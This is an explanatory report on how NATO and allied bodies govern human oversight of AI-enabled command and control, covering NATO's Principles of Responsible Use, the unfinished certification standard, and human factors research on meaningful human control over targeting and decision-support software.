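# Human Oversight of AI-Enabled Command and Control: NATO and Allied Human Factors Standards

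## What is AI-enabled command and control, and who makes rules for it?

Command and control, or C2, is the authority, people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. C2 is AI-enabled when artificial intelligence sorts incoming information, identifies objects, drafts plans or recommends actions. Most such software is used in headquarters, far from any weapon, and some of it does clerical work. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes AI FELIX, a NATO tool that reads a headquarters' incoming correspondence, suggests who should receive it and predicts whether it calls for a task. NATO says the tool takes an average of 27 seconds per document, compared with five to ten minutes for a person. Other tools directly affect the use of force, including the Maven Smart System, which NATO acquired in March 2025 for the command that runs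 its operations.

Misrouting a letter does little harm, but misidentifying what is standing in a field can lead to a strike that kills people. The officer who approved the strike will have to answer for it, though how much of the decision the officer really made depends on where the software was used in the headquarters' work.

### From sensor report to order

*AI in Military C2-Systems*, written by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, a study centre in the Netherlands, divides command and control into sensing, processing, sensemaking and deciding, followed by action and an assessment of the results. Suppose a joint headquarters has to keep a river crossing open, and enemy rocket launchers are hidden somewhere within range of it.

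Drones, satellites and ground units send in more material than analysts can review, and object detection helps with the backlog. A classification model, trained on labelled images, sorts the objects it finds in new images into categories it has learned. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists vehicles, aircraft, ships and infrastructure among the objects these models can identify. The model scores the strength of each match, and matches below a threshold that someone has chosen are not shown. For a match that is shown, the analyst might see a box around a shape in a tree line, with the label "rocket launcher" and the score.

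In the next step, data fusion, software combines the detection with radio intercepts, radar tracks and reports from units, and puts a symbol on a shared map. The software can mistakenly show one launcher seen by two sensors as two launchers, or show yesterday's position as today's. A language model may then condense the day's reports into a page for the morning briefing. Van Rijn and colleagues want data reduced to the essentials as it moves up the chain of command, without losing relevant facts. This is hard for people too, and the paper notes that staffs tend to overload their commanders.

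Meanwhile the planners work out courses of action, or alternative ways of dealing with the problem, such as striking the launchers, jamming their communications or moving the crossing. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Trabucco and Larsen quote the US First Army's description of a more ambitious scheme, which would calculate the results of many possible decisions in advance and present the best three or four to the commander.

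If the commander leans towards a strike, the launcher enters the targeting process. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them. The launcher goes onto a list of candidates, and after validation it can move to the joint target list or to a list of restricted targets. Software can rank the candidates and propose a weapon for each. Van Rijn and colleagues report that US Central Command's chief technology officer acknowledged that in 2023 Maven's AI did poorly at choosing the order of attacks and the weapons to use. AI models have improved a great deal since.

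Under the same doctrine, a legal assessment must precede any engagement. It covers military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality, and precautions in attack. Authority runs from the North Atlantic Council, where the allied governments sit, through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, and NATO wants control delegated as low as reasonably possible. An officer with that delegated authority approves the strike, and an order goes out. Afterwards, AI may help judge the damage.

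Armies have reason to automate parts of command and control because it is labour-intensive. According to van Rijn and colleagues, a single targeting centre employed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All the software in the example is decision support, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They point out that autonomous weapons need not contain any AI, and that some classifications include landmines. Autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack, whereas decision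 support can be used at every stage from choosing targets to reporting damage.

The two also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise does not consider a system that feeds information to a weapon to be an autonomous weapon, as long as a human makes the decision.

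The same piece of equipment can fall into either category. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine its category.

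The safeguard in decision support is the person who decides whether to act on the output, but this safeguard can be weaker than it looks. A tool that prioritises targets affects which targets its user sees. Kunertova notes that such tools also highlight some options and obscure others. The officer in the example can reject the launcher on the screen, but cannot consider that it might be a school bus the model mislabelled unless something prompts a second look. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can also weaken the safeguard. Part of the decision may even have been made years earlier, since developers have to settle general target types or models during design.

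Commanders have always depended on filtered information. Van Rijn and colleagues say that commanders should decide what reaches them by telling their staff how much detail to provide. This is workable with a human staff because a commander can ask an officer what she left out and why. When a trained model leaves something out, nobody may have chosen the omission, and the user may have no way to discover it. Commanders may also disregard a correct but unusual machine finding because they cannot check it.

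Legal responsibility stays with people, not the software. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

### Human factors and "the loop"

Human factors is the study of human abilities and limits, applied to the design of equipment, tasks and organisations. In the river-crossing headquarters, a human factors specialist would want to know how many alerts an analyst can check in an hour, whether the map distinguishes confirmed launchers from suspected ones, and how fatigue affects the analyst's checking and map reading at four in the morning. Much of this concerns situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

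Human factors integration (HFI) is the managed process of dealing with such questions throughout a system's life, from the first statement of need to retirement. Americans call it human systems integration (HSI). One of its basic tools is function allocation, the analysis that decides which tasks go to people and which to machines. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for a NATO research symposium, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and the state's ethical commitments as reasons for assigning a task to a person. These reasons vary from one use to another, so no single allocation suits every system. Late in a project, a human factors team can often do little more than write warnings and training courses. In its summary of the symposium, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) recorded a concern that human factors would again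 be the first thing sacrificed for speed.

Policy debates usually reduce function allocation to three phrases. With a human "in the loop", the system waits until a person approves its action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene. Patriot's manual mode is a clear example of a human in the loop, and auto-fire under a supervising operator is an example of a human on it.

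The phrases fit headquarters software less well. A fusion program or a summary often has no approval step, so a commander can be in the loop for a strike without having been in the loop for anything that made it look sensible. People also use the phrases inconsistently. General Philippe Lavigne, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, said the human in the loop would decide when using ANTICIPE, a prototype that tracks the information a commander most needs. Van Rijn and colleagues call for humans *on* the loop when they discuss AI that supports a commander's understanding of a situation. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, see a more basic problem with the idea of a supervising human in the loop, which came from machines with well-defined tasks, while newer AI is more capable and more interactive.

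The phrases also do not indicate whether the person has the time, understanding or power to change anything. Control is nominal when a person is assigned the role but lacks these. The opposite is meaningful human control (MHC), in which people can make informed choices in time to influence what the system does.

### Who can require what

No single body sets the rules. NATO can agree on principles and standards, but Trabucco and Larsen note that much of the authority over AI development and decisions lies with national governments. Defence ministries buy their own forces' systems and write their own policies. The European Union's AI Act generally excludes military systems, so it does not provide a common rule for them.

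The North Atlantic Council sets NATO policy. At this political level, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in 2021, and a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) has worked since 2022 to put them into practice. Military doctrine goes through the Military Committee, which represents the allies' armed forces. The committee's members approved NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), and a standardization agreement records the nations' agreement to use it.

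NATO members turn agreement into common practice through standardization. In its directive on the subject, NATO (2022) distinguishes two types of document, each of which can cover one or more standards. A NATO standardization agreement, or STANAG, records that member nations will implement a standard, in whole or in part and with or without reservations, to meet a need for interoperability, meaning the ability of allied forces to act together. NATO has promulgated more than 1,200 STANAGs. A standardization recommendation, or STANREC, is non-binding and lists standards for equipment that are useful but unrelated to interoperability.

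Anyone with an interest may propose a new standard. Staff of the responsible committee then ask the allies whether they see a need for it and have the capacity to do the work. If both conditions are met, the committee sets a task and a working group develops or selects the standard. If the standard is a STANAG, the nations then ratify it. A directive from a summit or the Council skips the initial vote because the allies have already endorsed it. An ally is committed only to what it promised in its ratification response, and if it is slow to act, the committees can only "encourage" it.

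Under these rules, a standard on how operators should supervise AI can become a STANAG only if allies regard it as a matter of interoperability. If they see it only as good practice, it belongs in a STANREC, which does not commit nations to follow it. NATO C2COE's *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020) contains an interoperability argument for a STANAG. Nations will implement AI differently, and their systems may run side by side in one operation, so a common way of describing what the human and the machine each do would help the commander plan with all of them. This argument supports a shared description of human roles more directly than a shared minimum of human control.

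The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization conducts research through studies and symposia. It does not issue binding standards, so ministries can choose whether to adopt its recommendations. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a panel group that studied meaningful human control (MHC) found broad agreement that such control is necessary but differing views on what it entails.

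The documents that result differ a good deal in force:

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or national law | States | Binding; overrides everything below |
| Directive | A ministry or a NATO body | Binding inside the issuing organisation where the wording is "shall" or "must" |
| Contract standard | The buyer, by citing it in a contract | Binding on the supplier |
| Ratified STANAG | The allies, each for itself | A commitment to implement, subject to reservations |
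| Policy or strategy | The Council or a ministry | A political commitment that needs other documents to reach a given system |
| Guidance, including most doctrine and STANRECs | Military staffs and standards bodies | Recommended practice |
| Research report | The HFM Panel and similar bodies | Evidence and advice |

This order is approximate. Policy ranks above contracts, but a supplier can ignore a policy that its contract does not mention, and a voluntary standard becomes binding on the supplier once the contract requires it. A document's wording can also mislead readers about whether its requirements are binding. NATO presents its targeting doctrine as guidance, but the doctrine's requirement for a legal assessment reflects the law of armed conflict, so commanders would have to make that assessment even if the doctrine did not exist.

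### Certification, accreditation and acceptance into service

Approval of a finished system also has several parts, which official statements do not always distinguish. Certification is a formal finding that a system meets a standard. Security accreditation is permission to run it on given networks. Acceptance into service is the user organisation's decision to take over the system and employ it. For the launcher detector, a test body might certify that it finds a specified share of the launchers in a specified collection of images, a security authority might allow it onto a secret network, and the headquarters' parent command would decide whether to use it.

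Each can exist without the others. A security authority assesses leaks, intrusions and access rights, so its permission is not evidence that a tired analyst will catch a false detection. That evidence must come from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Developers may use the evidence to build an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether new weapons are lawful under its Article 36. Trabucco and Larsen examine the question of how far that duty extends to decision support, among other legal questions.

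NATO's principles call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". That wording does not specify which procedure applies to an AI tool in a headquarters, or whether the procedure must assess the operator as well as the software. Test results apply to the version tested, but developers can update military software continuously, so whoever approves a system must also decide which changes require retesting.

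## What do NATO's own AI principles require, and how binding are they?

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. It sets out six Principles of Responsible Use in fewer than 200 words: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. According to the strategy's public summary, the principles apply to every type of AI, so they cover software that routes a headquarters' mail as well as software that finds rocket launchers. They also apply to systems that the allies and NATO "consider for deployment", which includes finished products that a ministry buys.

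The allies "commit" to the principles, which is fairly strong language for a strategy. But NATO describes them as a baseline, notes that some allies already have their own principles, and states that existing national and international obligations are unaffected. The summary contains no penalty for an ally that ignores the principles and names no body to judge compliance. The principles are a political commitment, and their effect on any system depends on how detailed they are and on what NATO and the allies have since developed from them.

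### What the principles mean for an operator

Lawfulness means developing and using AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where these apply. An officer considering a strike on the launcher near the river crossing would have to comply with that law even without the principle. The principle still matters in practice because software can make the legal assessment harder. If the officer sees only a label and a score, they cannot judge whether the strike would cause excessive civilian harm.

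The principle of responsibility and accountability requires people to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and human responsibility must be clear. NATO therefore has to be able to name someone who is accountable for the outcome. That could be the analyst who passed on the detection, the officer who approved the strike, the engineer who set the threshold or the official who accepted the software into service. The wording does not require that person to have had the power to change the result, so a headquarters could comply by naming an officer who had only nominal control.

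The explainability and traceability principle calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and procedures. A system might satisfy this principle by keeping detailed logs that investigators can use months later, even if its display doesn't help operators understand an output before they act on it. NATO does not specify whether every output needs an explanation. In its AI directive, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining an individual output can be impossible, and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall.

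The reliability principle requires explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing and assurance within them for as long as the system is in use. This should mean that operators know the system's limits. If developers tested the launcher detector only on summer imagery, the analyst needs to know that before relying on it in snow. A generous reader could take the testing of "capabilities" to include the analyst, since militaries often use that word for people and training as well as equipment.

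Bias mitigation involves proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in data sets and in the development and use of AI. NATO's explanation refers to bias against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity, so the drafters probably did not have in mind automation bias, an operator's tendency to accept the machine's output too readily. Bias in the "use" of AI might still include it.

None of these principles requires a person to approve a machine's recommendation, or even an attack. Only governability deals directly with human control.

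### Governability

Under this principle, the allies and NATO will develop and use AI applications according to their intended functions. The applications must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system shows unintended behaviour.

The phrase "allow for" refers to how a system is designed. A system with an off switch satisfies it even if the headquarters has trained nobody to use the switch, or has assigned the only person authorized to use it to a different shift.

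"Appropriate" doesn't specify how much interaction is required. If targeting software proposes 40 candidates an hour and a single officer reviews them all, the officer has 90 seconds for each, including the time to open the imagery. That might be plenty for launchers in an empty desert but far too little on the edge of a town. NATO provides no method for telling the two situations apart and sets no minimum for the officer's time, understanding or authority.

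The ability to detect unintended consequences could belong to a person or to a second program that monitors the first. The difference matters because an analyst who sees only the detector's output may notice when it mislabels something as a launcher but will rarely notice when it misses one. It is also unclear which errors count as unintended. Developers expect a detector to make some mistakes, and a headquarters accepts a certain error rate when it takes the system into service. A school bus labelled as a launcher may fall within that rate, in which case the system would be performing as its testers expected even though the label was wrong.

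Disengagement and deactivation suit machines that act by themselves. When an operator turns off Patriot's auto-fire mode, the battery stops engaging targets independently. If a headquarters turns off its data-fusion software mid-operation, it loses its map, and the staff who used to keep one by hand may have moved to other jobs. Turning the software off also does not change what the commander already believes from earlier output. NATO offers these steps only as examples, so a headquarters could choose milder ones, such as hiding one category of detection or returning to an earlier version of the model. The principle does not assign anyone the authority to act in time, and a watch officer who suspects a fault overnight may have to wait for a contractor.

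There are decent reasons for writing the principle this loosely. Thirty allies had to agree on it, and a minimum review time that made sense for targeting would make no sense for sorting mail. NATO also intended the principles to be a foundation for more detailed best practices. On that view, the gaps are acceptable as long as someone fills them later. NATO gave that job to a review board.

### The review board and the missing standard

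Defence ministers agreed to establish this board, the DARB, on 13 October 2022. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board's published mandate is to produce toolkits, guide NATO bodies in applying the principles, and give allies a forum to compare practice. The mandate does not include the power to stop a project.

NATO's own bodies have firmer duties under this arrangement than the allies do. Leaders of NATO's AI projects must periodically complete self-assessments of how well they follow the principles. Allies can choose whether to use the same toolkits.

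Self-assessment has some merit, since a project team knows its system better than any outsider and has to think about the principles to fill in the form. But the team also wants its project to succeed, and the mandate does not provide for an independent check of its answers. Nor does the mandate set an interval between assessments or specify what happens if a team reports that its operators cannot supervise the system properly. NATO also instructs the board to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That instruction is reasonable, but it could easily be used against a requirement for extra operators or longer trials.

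The board's main product was supposed to be a responsible-AI certification standard. The board started work on it at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that it was due by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and help companies and institutions make sure that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values. NATO's bodies would have to comply with it "once issued".

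The deadline passed without a public announcement that the standard was complete. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a May presentation from NATO headquarters, listed standards among the board's tasks but no finished certification standard among NATO's milestones. That omission is weak evidence by itself because the milestones were mostly strategies and policies. One of the main challenges the presentation listed was that technology was moving faster than the development of rules and standards. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence, which supports the board's work, still described the standard as in development.

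Two years later, the standard's status remains unclear. The detailed timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the February 2023 meeting but not the standard's completion. NATO still describes the board there as the focal point for responsible AI. Public searches find no text of the standard. NATO may have finished it and kept it internal, or may have absorbed the work into other tools.

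Some evidence suggests that NATO has unpublished tools. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* (2024), Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team had developed a version of its toolkit with NATO. The American original is an interactive checklist that leads programme managers through the relevant law, ethics and good practice. The NATO version follows NATO's principles and, according to Johnson, was not publicly available. NATO's projects may therefore have had more detailed guidance than outsiders can examine.

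Even a finished standard might not have ensured human control. NATO planned a "process standard", which prescribes steps to follow. It might require a project team to identify the operators, analyse their tasks and record how they can override the system. A performance standard would set a result, for example that analysts working a night shift must catch nine out of ten false detections planted among real ones. A process standard can require such a trial, but a team could still follow every step and field a system whose operators miss most of its errors.

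### What the 2024 revision added

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024. Its public summary keeps the wording of the six principles and puts more emphasis on how to apply them. The desired outcomes include a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) landscape. These elements would use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that helps companies develop technology with both civilian and military uses. DIANA's network had 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024.

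Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) points out that the language on testing hardened, from national test centres that "could support" NATO's AI ambitions in 2021 to new elements that "will utilize" DIANA's centres in 2024. NATO also wrote that allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether an application can be used safely and in accordance with the principles, and that they can test under varying technological, procedural and operational conditions. Varying the procedural and operational conditions would let testers examine how a staff uses a tool, as well as how the tool performs alone. However, the summary does not make passing a test at one of these facilities a condition for deployment.

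The revision also shows how little NATO had in place to apply its principles. The reliability principle refers to "established" certification procedures, but three years after adopting it, NATO wrote that it still needed a better understanding of which testers, safety bodies and certification functions existed. Its goal was a "baseline recommendation" of best practices for testing and certifying AI. The summary lists accountability in human-machine teams as an issue that merits attention but makes no proposal for it. By contrast, NATO wanted "measurable steps" on AI adoption through its defence planning process, in which allies commit to providing military capabilities.

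Newer, general-purpose models pose a further difficulty. NATO's revised strategy distinguishes them from narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks. Reliability depends on a well-defined use case, which a launcher detector has but a staff officer's language model lacks unless the headquarters limits what people may use it for. The same model might summarise the day's reports and suggest courses of action, and the reader needs to check these outputs in quite different ways.

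### Speed and the Alliance Digital Strategy

NATO's January 2026 Alliance Digital Strategy, which covers networks, data, cloud services and skills as well as AI, states that the wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated", with "consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use. This is weaker than the 2021 commitment to AI applications "in accordance with" the principles, because someone can consider a principle and then decide against it. The new wording does not repeal the 2021 commitment, though, and elsewhere in the strategy NATO includes adherence to the principles among its priorities.

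Speed is a priority throughout the document. NATO wants its commanders to have "decision superiority", data flowing from sensors to weapons, and real-time predictive analytics. It encourages experiments that fail fast and proposes to adapt its operational and security accreditation processes where they slow deployment. This continues the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, under which the allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months.

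The strategy does not explicitly require human oversight of AI. It refers to human-machine collaboration, and its most relevant provision concerns training, which must cover how personnel interact with AI-enabled systems to ensure responsible use and "trust in machine-supported operations". A human factors specialist would object to trust as a goal in itself, because too much of it produces automation bias. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive has a better formulation, in which training helps users calibrate their trust, relying on the system more where it performs well and less where it does not. NATO's named indicators of progress include the gains in operational effectiveness that it attributes to AI and automated decision aids. None of them measures whether operators catch errors, although NATO plans to define more indicators in later implementation plans.

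Under the strategy, NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to achieve its objectives, while nations receive only advice and strong encouragement. That advice becomes mandatory when a nation joins the federated networks that NATO sets up for political and military consultation and for NATO-led operations. This currently does little for human control, because the AI clause that a nation would have to accept is mainly about using more AI. But if NATO added a requirement for human oversight to the conditions for joining a network, every nation that connected would have to meet it.

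### Principles without a test

An obvious objection to NATO's principles is that they bind nobody without a test, because any project can declare itself compliant. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes NATO's David van Weel as saying that principles are nice but "need to be verifiable as well". He described plans for test centres where allies could verify AI against common protocols.

The complaint goes too far if taken literally. The principles give the allies a shared vocabulary, make NATO's project leads accountable, and give parliaments and auditors a standard to hold ministries to. They also forbid a few things fairly clearly, such as fielding a system that nobody can shut down. But the complaint is right about the harder issue of whether an operator has enough time and understanding. One headquarters could give its officer 90 seconds for each target and another could give ten minutes,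 and both could report appropriate human-machine interaction. NATO has published nothing that would show either to be wrong.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that certification belongs to sovereign allies, because the allies own most of the forces and weapons, answer for them under international law, and would be unlikely to let a NATO committee approve or reject their systems. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, requires a senior officer responsible for AI to be satisfied that AI developed by another country meets British policy before British forces use it. A statement of ethical assurance must support that finding. The ministry warns that partners may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with its policy. A NATO certificate might inform this check but would not replace it.

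This reply is convincing for a system that one ally builds, tests and uses by itself. It is less convincing in a coalition, where an officer from one country may have to act on a detection from another country's model. Without a common test, each ally has to repeat its partners' work or trust their results. Johnson told Breaking Defense that if the allies aligned their processes, one could accept a model that another had certified, and save considerable time. The reply also depends on every ally having the people and facilities to certify AI. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) found that the allies differ widely in their investment and interest in new technologies, and that this complicates standardization. Small defence ministries in particular may have to rely on the supplier's evidence.

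Much of that evidence will come from the United States, where policy has changed since 2021. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute, argues that competition with China has led Washington to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapon systems they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. If that assumption no longer holds, national checks become more important. So does a common test, because allies cannot tell from the agreed wording alone whether two of them have begun to read it differently.

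The sovereignty argument is weak when NATO itself is the buyer, because no single nation owns AI FELIX or NATO's Maven system, and there may be no national authority responsible for certifying them. NATO promised in 2021 to conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI, and its project leads must assess their own projects against the principles. Unless the allies arrange an outside check, NATO will both buy the software and judge whether its operators can control it.

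## What do NATO's human factors researchers mean by meaningful human control?

NATO's principle of governability calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" but sets no minimum. Since at least 2019, researchers under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel have tried to describe what a person needs in order to control an AI system. Their advice is much more detailed than NATO's principles.

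The researchers took their main term, "meaningful human control" (MHC), from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 popularised it from 2013. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI-based systems* (van Diggelen, 2019) summarises two sides of that debate. One side held that battle had become too fast for human involvement, so forces needed autonomous AI. The other wanted people to control each individual attack and saw a ban on fully autonomous weapons as the only way to guarantee this. Van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, used the example of a warship crew that notices small boats approaching, some probably fishing boats and others probably fast attack craft. The crew has little time and too much information, and neither position would help much in designing software for it.

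The panel began with an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, a small group that assessed whether the subject deserved a full study. The team drew on the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and British, Dutch, German and Swedish research institutes, and produced six dimensions of human control. After a workshop, HFM-322, a task group, HFM-330, spent four years on the subject, with members from at least seven countries. A symposium, HFM-377, addressed human control in information warfare while the task group's report was still a draft. NATO released the final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

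### The working description

Michael Boardman and David McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory set out HFM-330's description of control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. People have control when they have "the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems". Their influence must let them bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, immediately or later. The group meant this as a common starting point for its research, and it would need more detail to work as a legal definition.

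Earlier work for the exploratory team distinguished "meaningful" control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, from "effective" control, which serves military performance. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with dogs. A drug dealer may control an attack dog effectively, but the paper's example of meaningful control is a police officer with a well-trained police dog. HFM-330's wording does not make this distinction, so an officer who knowingly ordered an unlawful strike could still have a high degree of control in the group's sense. A finding that people control a system therefore cannot replace the legal assessment of a strike.

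HFM-330's description also requires enough influence to produce or prevent an effect, which mostly avoids the problem that influence can be too weak to count as control. Flemisch and colleagues, several of whom belonged to HFM-330, define control as influence strong enough to keep a situation in the region that the controller prefers. An analyst who can attach a comment to a detection has some influence, but has no control if the software forwards the detection anyway and nobody reads the comment.

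The opposite of meaningful human control is nominal control, which Boardman and McNeish associate with including people mainly to satisfy a policy. They connect it with Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator absorbs the blame for a machine's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. For example, if an officer approves 40 targets an hour because the battle plan depends on that rate, and one turns out to be a school bus, the log will record the approval but may not record that the officer had no time to open the image. Nominal control can also be more dangerous than openly having no control, because a headquarters that believes it has a human check may do without other safeguards.

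### Six dimensions of control

The exploratory team treated each dimension as a matter of degree that can change during an operation. The first, freedom of choice, is the degree to which a user can choose from all the courses of action available. If a planning tool offers only three ways to strike the rocket launchers near the river crossing, the commander has some choice, but it excludes moving the crossing, which might have been better. Planners can widen the choice by adding their own options.

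The user must also be able to influence the system's behaviour, either in real time or by setting limits in advance. An analyst who can only accept or reject each detection can correct individual errors but cannot prevent similar ones. If the analyst can raise the detection threshold or exclude a district full of farm machinery, they can influence later detections as well.

The user needs enough time to take in the information, decide, and still affect the result. If an officer has three minutes to review a target but needs ten to reach the unit that will fire, a change of mind in the third minute may come too late.

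Two of the dimensions concern understanding. Situation understanding means having an accurate enough picture of what is happening outside the headquarters. An analyst who knows that buses evacuated a school along the tree line that morning will consider that a long vehicle parked there could be a bus, but the detector may not have that information. System understanding means knowing the software's current state, where its information came from, how good that information is, and why the software made a recommendation. A staff officer with good system understanding would know that the launcher's position on the map dates from yesterday.

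The last dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, including how its physical and information environment will affect it. A staff might understand today's output and still not know what the detector will do when snow falls or the enemy puts out decoys. Language models are especially hard to predict because they can give different answers to the same request.

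Improving one dimension can worsen another. A display that shows the source and age of every report helps an officer understand the system but takes longer to read. Dividing the review among four people gives each more time, but each may see only part of the situation. The dimensions have no minimum values or formula for combining them, and HFM-330's sample requirements leave each project to fill in the numbers. Averaging the dimensions would be a mistake, because an officer who has all day to study a target but no means of stopping the strike has no control over it.

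### Control in advance and by many people

The NATO Science and Technology Organization classifies control by who exercises it, when they exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. Real-time control happens while the system is working. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of the raid on Osama bin Laden, which the president could have aborted because the White House Situation Room was connected to the site. Prior control happens beforehand, through limits, instructions and rules of engagement. Flemisch and colleagues also call prior control "indirect control", but HFM-330's report treats direct versus indirect as a separate distinction.

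Prior control is sometimes the only kind available. Boardman and McNeish mention broken communications, defensive weapons that must respond faster than a person can, more systems than people can supervise, and information too complex for people to process. If the headquarters expects jamming to cut it off from a forward unit that runs its own copy of the launcher detector, the commander can limit the unit's use of the detector to the east bank for the next six hours, exclude vehicles near buildings, and set conditions under which the unit must stop using it.

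The people who set these limits have to foresee the legal and moral problems. If refugees cross to the east bank in the second hour, the limits may no longer be suitable, and the commander may be unable to change them. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that control weakens as delay and complexity grow, until most people involved would no longer call it control. Limiting the area is one remedy, but they warn that it might not satisfy a law requiring meaningful as well as effective control. A six-hour limit on one river bank is therefore much easier to defend than a general instruction that remains in force for months.

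Prior control is also shared among many people. In 2020 the UK gave a United Nations expert group a chart of "touchpoints", the moments in a weapon's life when someone can exert or enable control. For the launcher detector, these would include choosing the training images, conducting the legal review, setting the threshold and staffing the night shift. Sharing control in this way can be fairer to the officer at the screen. Flemisch and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of responsibility in which drunk drivers are to blame for a crash even if they could no longer avoid it, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. Similarly, a commander who assigned one officer to review 40 targets an hour might be responsible for a mistake that the officer had no real chance of catching.

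However, when many people share control, each can point to somebody else. Boardman and McNeish therefore include clear lines of accountability, and a record of who is responsible for the system's effects, among the measures that support control. They also adapt a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues that sorts such measures by type and time:

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
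|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review, policy, standards | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether policy worked |
| People and organisation | Function allocation, training | Operating procedures, records of responsibility | Incident analysis, reports of failure or misuse |
| Technical | Testing, review of training data | Limits for the mission, monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Retraining with data from use |

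### From law and design to debrief

HFM-330 arranged the same kinds of activity into a lifecycle. Law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture influence all of it. During design and development, engineers and human factors specialists analyse the users' tasks and decide how to allocate functions between people and machines. Boardman and McNeish think this stage has the most apparent effect on human involvement. They also want project teams to treat losing that involvement as a separate risk and to review it as the design changes.

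Testers then check the software against its specification and assess the human role across all intended uses. Before a mission, the force trains with the system and adapts its limits to the theatre. During the mission, commanders and operators supervise the system or rely on the limits already in place. In the debrief, they examine whether people used it as intended. They might find, for example, that night-shift analysts accepted every detection, in which case the headquarters may need more analysts rather than a better model.

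The stages do not have to follow a fixed order. A new operating environment or policy change can require another round of design and testing, sometimes in the field. Boardman and McNeish stress the need for debriefs after a system enters service and after developers retrain its model. They also want staff to have a way to report a loss of human control, much as they would report an equipment fault.

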